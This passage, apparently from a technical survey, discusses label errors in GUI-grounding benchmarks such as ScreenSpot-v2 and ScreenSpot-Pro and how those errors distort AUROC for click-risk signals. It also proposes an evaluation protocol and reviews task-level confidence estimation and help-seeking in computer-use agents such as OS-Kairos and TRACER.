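A risk signal can look worse than it is when the dataset marks a good click as wrong. To audit the datasets, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 random items from each and mixed them so that annotators didn't know which dataset an item came from. Most of the problems they found were boxes that mismatched the element by more than about 40% of its area. The others were boxes around the wrong element and instructions that fitted several elements. The audit found 1.8% of ScreenSpot-Pro's items ambiguous, although Li and colleagues wrote that their review of the dataset left only one target per instruction.

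Zhou and colleagues had a stake in the result, since their own dataset came out best at 2.6%. Even so, the ScreenSpot-v2 figure is concerning because it implies about 137 questionable labels, more than twice the number of errors POINTS-GUI-G-8B makes there. Many of those labels won't change a grade, because a click near the middle of an element usually lands inside even a badly fitted box.

Scoring clicks by boxes can also mark good clicks as wrong, even when the boxes are accurate. In a web shop, a product's picture and its name often open the same page, but the dataset has a box around only one of them. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a click as correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the target. Its software clicks a point in a real browser, blocks any request that would change the server, and records what happened, such as the address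 of the page that would have opened.

The experiment used two web applications, the code-hosting site Gitea and the shop Oscar, and three grounding models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the clicks that the box rule rejected, 18% to 21% on Gitea and 30% to 38% on Oscar carried out the instruction. The result doesn't depend on instructions that quote the element's text. After a language model rewrote the instructions as ordinary requests, the shares were still 14% on Gitea and 35% on Oscar.

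ScreenSpot-v2 has only screenshots, so people had to judge the rejected clicks. They reviewed 360 of these clicks, from 11 models, without seeing the models' names, and judged 6.4% to be good. The share was 14.4% on web pages and about 1% on phones and desktops. By model, it was 20.6% for the three larger grounders and 2.9% for the 3-billion-parameter ones.

These mistakes lower the measured AUROC. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the clicks marked wrong are really fine, and have risk scores like those of other good clicks, then

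$$
\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} .
$$

The best measured AUROC for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-v2, 0.843, would correspond to a true value of 0.93 if $\varepsilon$ were 20.6%. Yuan and colleagues didn't test that model or any risk signal, so this estimate shows only how large the effect might be.

The assumption about scores probably fails for some signals, which could change their ranking. If two links open the same page but only one is marked as the target, repeated clicks may split between them. Self-consistency would then give the click low confidence, and if the agent's own click landed on the unmarked link, the box rule would count it as an error, making the low confidence appear justified. Signals based on scatter may therefore look better on web pages than they are.

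When Kumar and colleagues widened the boxes by 5 and 10 pixels, every winner stayed the same. But this check only covers clicks that just miss a box, and a duplicate link can be hundreds of pixels away. Three of the four Argus datasets consist of desktop software, where Yuan and colleagues found few duplicates, so duplicates may mostly be a problem in ScreenSpot-v2. However, their desktop sample had only 111 clicks and didn't include professional programs, where a toolbar button and a menu entry often run the same command.

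Terse instructions cause errors of another kind. In *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved 38% of the ScreenSpot-Pro items with the original instructions. Retrying the failures with reworded instructions raised the total to 57%, eliminating about three in ten of the original errors. A second attempt would have corrected a few of these even without rewording, but a confidence signal that only detected vague instructions would still have an advantage on this dataset.

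Papers don't always use the same items, either. *GUI-Libra* (2026) uses 1,555 items from ScreenSpot-Pro and 1,269 from ScreenSpot-v2, while *Phi-Ground Tech Report* uses 1,534 from ScreenSpot-Pro. If the 47 ScreenSpot-Pro items missing from *Phi-Ground Tech Report* were all ones a model gets wrong, leaving them out would raise its accuracy from 40% to 41.2%. That wouldn't change any conclusion about signals, but it makes differences of about a point between papers unreliable.

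### A protocol for the next comparison

Even with perfect labels, Argus would still evaluate agents that click after a single look, so its rankings partly reflect errors that an agent with zooming tools wouldn't make. The API vendors have also released newer models since then, and given the weak transfer between API-only models, there is little reason to expect the old rankings to hold for the new ones.

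A better comparison would include the following:

1. **Splits by application.** Whole applications go into either calibration or test, and all items from one screenshot stay together. On ScreenSpot-Pro, one could calibrate on five of the 23 applications, test on the other 18, and rotate. Reporting the random split as well would show how much the probes gain from familiar software.

2. **Intervals over items.** Resample the test applications or screenshots rather than the splits, and give the interval for the difference between two signals on the same clicks. If two AUROCs of 0.82 have a correlation of 0.7, their difference has a standard error of about 0.016 on OSWorld-G. Detecting a gap of 0.02 reliably would take well over 1,000 items.

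3. **A choice made before the test.** Researchers should pick each family's signal on the calibration set, then report its test result even if another member of the family did better. They should also report how far a fixed default, such as SEP, falls short of the winner.

4. **Several metrics.** Papers should report AUROC, the Brier score and coverage at a stated error rate. Results by application and element type belong beside the averages, because pooling can hide overconfidence, as Lin and colleagues found for agents at later stages of long tasks.

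5. **Missing targets and a way to refuse.** Models differ enormously here. On 900 such items, with a prompt that told the model how to refuse, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused 78.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 18.1% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 0.2%. These items need their own results, including false refusals on ordinary instructions.

6. **Equal numbers of calls.** Argus gave its sampling signals more clicks than its perturbation signals. In a side test, Kumar and colleagues computed the dispersion scores from *SafeGround* with 11 clicks, three of them from reworded instructions and three from altered screenshots. One of these scores ranked misses by size better than any other signal in four of five cells, but it also used more clicks. Every signal should get the same number, and zooming in should be one of the alternatives, since it uses calls too.

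7. **Format failures in their own column.** Gemini used scientific notation for coordinates on about 2% of calls, on top of its mixed conventions and missing confidences. A paper should state how many answers its code couldn't read, whether they count as errors, and what each AUROC is without them.

8. **A hand check of the errors.** Someone should look at each click that the box rule rejects and accept any element with the same effect. For a model with 57 errors on ScreenSpot-v2, this is an afternoon's work at most. Writing new instructions takes more care. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MMBench-GUI*, report that reviewers edited about 35% of the instructions a language model had proposed and discarded 4.3%, some because they fitted several similar elements.

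9. **A new ranking for each new model.** The test should use the tools, image size and prompt that the agent will have in service. For an open-weight model, a few hundred labelled clicks are enough to fit a probe and confirm that it beats a token signal by a wide margin. For an API-only model, the same labels can eliminate the signals at chance level. If the remaining ones are within about 0.05 of each other, the operator may as well take the cheapest.

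## From single clicks to whole tasks

If each click in a 20-click task is 97% likely to be right, errors are independent, and any wrong click makes the task fail, the task succeeds with probability $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. In real tasks, errors cluster, some mistakes can be undone, and a correct click can be part of a wrong plan. Calibrated risk scores for single clicks can therefore give a badly wrong probability for the whole task.

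### Why click probabilities don't simply multiply

Let $R$ be the probability that all $T$ clicks are right. Lin and colleagues point out that the exact product uses conditional probabilities:

$$
R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t, \qquad q_t = P(\text{click } t \text{ is right} \mid \text{all earlier clicks were right}).
$$

Multiplying the plain 97% figures is correct only if earlier successes don't change the odds of the next one. With 20 clicks that are each right 97% of the time, $R$ can be anything from 40% (if no run has more than one wrong click) to 97% (if all the wrong clicks fall in the same 3% of runs). In a more realistic case, half the tasks use a familiar program where clicks are 99.5% reliable, half use one where they are 94.5% reliable, and 61% of the tasks succeed.

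Results from phone agents show this kind of clustering. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on recorded phone tasks. The reported percentages are consistent with 854 steps in 161 tasks, an average of 5.3 steps per task. The third column below raises each agent's step accuracy to the power of 5.3.

| Agent | Steps right (%) | Tasks expected if errors were independent (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
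| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 61.36 | 7 | 14.29 |
| GPT-4o | 76.35 | 24 | 39.13 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, fine-tuned | 84.78 | 42 | 55.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 85.83 | 44 | 62.11 |
| OS-Kairos, with help on some steps | 95.90 | 80 | 88.20 |

Every agent completes more tasks than we would predict by assuming that errors at different steps are independent. The screens were recorded, so a mistake at one step couldn't change the next screenshot. The extra successes therefore come from differences between tasks, partly in difficulty and partly in length.

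In a live task, one mistake can also cause the next. Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and found that errors clustered for both models they tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the step accuracies always underestimated the probability of success. In chains of text questions, they found clustering in only one of four conditions, and that result was barely significant.

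Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If an agent reports 99% confidence in clicks that are right 97% of the time, multiplying its confidences gives a task success rate of 82% instead of 54%. In the question chains, overconfidence outweighed clustering, so the product of the stated confidences was too high. Neither experiment used screens, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger for a computer-use agent.

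If the agent notices and undoes half its wrong clicks, the success rate rises from 54% to 74%. But an agent can also hit every button accurately while changing the wrong setting. If its plan is right only 90% of the time, the original 54% falls to 49%. Lin and colleagues call the uncertainty from wrong clicks grounding uncertainty and the uncertainty from bad plans decision uncertainty. They note that a benchmark that records only final success can't separate the two.

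Error guarantees for single clicks also weaken over a task. Without knowing how errors depend on each other, we can only guarantee that 20 clicks, each with a 1% error limit, have at most a 20% chance of containing an error. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a limit of 0.25% per click. Under the bound that *SafeGround* uses, certifying that limit takes 1,197 accepted calibration clicks without an error. Those clicks would also have to resemble the ones in a run, but a single mistake during a run can take the agent to screens missing from the calibration set.

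### Will the run succeed, and should this click go ahead?

A task-level confidence score estimates $P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, the probability that the task will succeed given the run so far. Here $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds, and $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, including the screens, the actions and their results.

The step-level question is whether the agent should carry out its next action or do something else, such as asking the user. Lin and colleagues express this as the intervention advantage

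$$
A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervention } i, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t],
$$

where $U$ measures how good the outcome is. The agent should intervene when the advantage exceeds the cost of intervening. This extends the cost rule for single clicks to choices whose effects may appear many steps later.

Two runs can have the same 40% risk of failure but need different responses. In one, the agent can't find a setting, and a hint from the user would raise its chance of success from 60% to 95%. In the other, the agent may have sent an email to the wrong person ten clicks ago, and asking the user now would barely change the chance of success. An agent that only compares risk with a fixed threshold would treat the two runs alike.

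Timing matters for the same reason. Asking is most useful before an irreversible action, even if the evidence of trouble is still weak. An agent that waits will have more evidence, but by then asking may no longer help.

### Which steps in a failed run were wrong?

A step-level score needs labelled steps for training and testing. For a single click, the target box provides the label. A long task often has several valid routes, so there may be no single correct box for each step. The alternative that takes the least work is to label every step with the final outcome of its run.

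These labels are very inaccurate as judgements of individual clicks. In the 20-click example, 46% of runs fail, but a failed run contains only 1.3 wrong clicks on average, so about 93% of the clicks labelled as failures were right. The labels are still suitable for estimating whether the whole task will succeed, because that estimate should be low in a run that will fail, even after a correct click.

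Lin and colleagues describe two other conventions. A local label records whether the step achieved its immediate goal, and a survival label records whether the task can still succeed afterwards. Opening the wrong document fails the local test but passes the survival test, since the agent can close it again. With survival labels, a task succeeds exactly when every step does, but nobody can observe these labels directly. One way to estimate them is to restart the task from each intermediate state and count how often it succeeds. For a 20-step task, ten restarts per state means 200 partial runs. This is possible on a virtual machine that can be reset, but not with a live shop or a real email account.

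In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used inherited labels to train task-level confidence. The agents, based on Qwen2.5-7B, worked only with text, in the games ALFWorld and TextWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. At each step, the agent wrote an action and its confidence $c$ that the run would succeed. In the main version, part of its reward was $1 - (c - Y)^2$, where $Y$ was the final outcome.

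Such a score can look good because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. Nearness to the end matters because failed runs tend to last longer. In ALFWorld, 20.1% of runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so failed runs must have been about four times as long on average. A step counter can therefore predict failure without any information about the agent's actions.

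On recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had AUROCs of 0.787 in ALFWorld, 0.855 in TextWorld and 0.799 in WebShop. The trained confidence had AUROCs of 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850 respectively, so it beat this predictor only in WebShop. Lin and colleagues tested four models on text tasks of up to 50 steps, and stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They recommend measuring calibration separately at fixed checkpoints.

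Hathidara separated the three explanations by looking at the first few steps and by comparing different attempts at the same task. The table shows results for live agents in ALFWorld, with the range across four versions of the confidence reward.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, first three steps, all runs | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| AUROC, first step, all runs | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
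| AUROC, first three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Expected calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps (%) | 49 | 56–66 |
| Success if the agent attempts only the more confident half of tasks (%) | 36.2 | 34.9–36.2 |

Training helped the agent recognise hard tasks sooner, but it didn't detectably improve its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. That comparison used only 15 to 20 tasks per version, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Much of the drop in calibration error came from lower confidence overall, with the average falling from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. An operator who used the score to skip half the tasks would have gained nothing from the training.

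In TextWorld, the AUROC for attempts at the same task did improve, by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. An agent deciding whether to abandon its current attempt needs to tell successful attempts at a task from failing ones, and so far the evidence that it can comes from one text game.

### Scoring a run from all its steps

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues estimated the probability that a finished run had succeeded, using token probabilities from every step. Their agents answered questions by writing Python code and calling tools, without a graphical interface. They reduced each run to 48 numbers, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and how many steps there were, and used logistic regression to estimate the probability of success from these numbers. The version in the table drops the numbers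 that don't help. The figures are AUROCs on SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard expert questions).

| Confidence score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated by the agent | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Token probability, average over all steps | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| Regression on the whole run | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

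Using the whole run instead of only the last step improves AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09. On HLE, it also reduces expected calibration error from 0.686 to 0.031 and the Brier score from 0.561 to 0.090. But the regression probably learned mainly that the agent usually fails on HLE. Its AUROC there is only 0.644, and if the agent answered about a tenth of the questions correctly, a constant confidence of 0.1 would also have a Brier score of 0.09.

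Zhang and colleagues also found that the regression did better than neural networks with only 100 to 400 labelled runs, which is encouraging because runs on real software are expensive to collect. However, a score for a finished run can only help the user decide whether to check the result. The method would have to work on partial runs to stop a bad click.

Averaging error risk over steps can hide a single high-risk step. Suppose one click in a 20-click run has a 90% risk of error and the others have 2% each. The average risk is 6.4%, the same as in a second run where every click has that risk. If the errors are independent, the first run has a 7% chance of containing no errors, while the second has a 27% chance.

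*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives more weight to the worst steps. A step's risk is the largest of four weighted signals: how improbable the words were, how closely the agent repeated itself, how poorly a tool's output matched the request, and how poorly the user's reply matched the agent's message. The run's risk combines the highest step risk with the average over the riskiest steps.

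They tested this on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers by talking with them and using tools. AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809 across three models and three domains, and was higher than every baseline's in all nine combinations. But the samples are small enough that with 50 airline tasks, each run once and half of them failures, an AUROC of 0.735 would have a standard error of about 0.07. Taking the largest signal at each step instead of adding the signals raised AUROC by 0.03 or less in eight of the nine combinations, so the evidence for that design choice is weak.

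Tayebati and colleagues also tested how early the score could warn of failure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the retail domain, the score crossed its threshold within the first 20% of the run in 97.3% of failed tasks, compared with 66.2% for semantic entropy. They don't report how often it did so in successful tasks. The AUROC for this model and domain was only 0.673. If the warning score separates runs no better than that, a threshold that catches 97.3% of failures must flag at least 31% of successes, and about 90% if the scores are normally distributed, which would be too many for the warning to be useful.

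The method would need changes before it could work on graphical interfaces. Its word-probability signal excludes purely numeric tokens, which a model uses to give click coordinates. The repetition signal might transfer more easily, since an agent that keeps clicking the same unresponsive button is probably stuck.

### Asking for help during a task

False alarms add up over a task. In a 20-click task with 97% accuracy per click, a score that flags 80% of wrong clicks and 20% of right ones would interrupt the user 4.4 times on average, and 3.9 of those interruptions would be unnecessary. If the user always supplied the right click when asked, the task success rate would rise from 54% to 89%. To interrupt only once per task on average, the agent would have to ask about only 5% of its clicks.

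OS-Kairos is an agent trained to identify steps where it needs help. Cheng and colleagues ran OS-Atlas-Pro-7B on real phones while GPT-4o, assisted by software that located elements on the screen, rated each step from 1 to 5. After checking the data, they trained the agent to output a rating with each action. In use, it asks for help when the rating falls below a threshold. Because the agent is trained on GPT-4o's ratings, its own ratings may not match whether the click was right.

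OS-Kairos completed 88.20% of the recorded tasks, compared with 14.29% for the original model. Much of that gain comes from training on the new data, since the fine-tuned model reached 55.90% without help.

Cheng and colleagues report that more than 70% of requests for help were justified, so fewer than 30% were false alarms. They don't give the number of requests in their main results, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If OS-Kairos without help would get as many steps right as the fine-tuned model, and every answer fixes the step, then help corrected about 95 of the 854 steps. If 70% of requests were justified, OS-Kairos made about 136 of them, or 0.8 per task. Asking equally often but at random would have raised step accuracy to only about 87%, compared with 95.90% for OS-Kairos.

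The benefit also depends on who answers. On 50 live phone tasks, the original model completed 26%. OS-Kairos completed 70% when a person helped, but only 32% when GPT-4o did, a gain of three tasks over the original model. A person needed fewer than five steps on average to do these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about tasks of 20 clicks or more.

Simply telling a model to ask when it is unsure was less reliable. With such a prompt, GPT-4o's success on the recorded tasks rose from 39.13% to 46.58%, but OS-Atlas-Pro-7B's fell from 14.29% to 9.94%.

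The agent in *VeriOS* (2025) first classifies the situation as normal or as one of several untrustworthy types, such as an unexpected pop-up. It asks the user whenever the situation is untrustworthy. Once the user answers, the agent must act, which prevents endless questions but forces it to guess if the answer is unclear. *ColorAgent* (2025) adopts this approach and trains one model on both when to ask and how to use the reply. Because the agent decides by category rather than by a numerical threshold, an operator has no simple cut-off to adjust if it asks too often.

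The number of questions an agent asks doesn't fully measure the burden on the user. Confirming a button takes a moment, while explaining a company's expense policy may take several minutes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives language-model agents a budget of user attention for the whole task and compares them at equal use of attention as well as at equal numbers of questions. A computer-use agent with such a budget would have to decide whether to ask about a doubtful click now or save the attention for a question about a later payment.

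Some users want the agent to ask questions even when it is confident. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, participants wanted the agent to explain its plans and ask before important clicks, and were especially cautious about personal and financial data. They also wanted to stay involved in tasks whose results are hard to verify. Failing to ask could be particularly harmful for these users, because they may not notice a wrong click until much later in the task.
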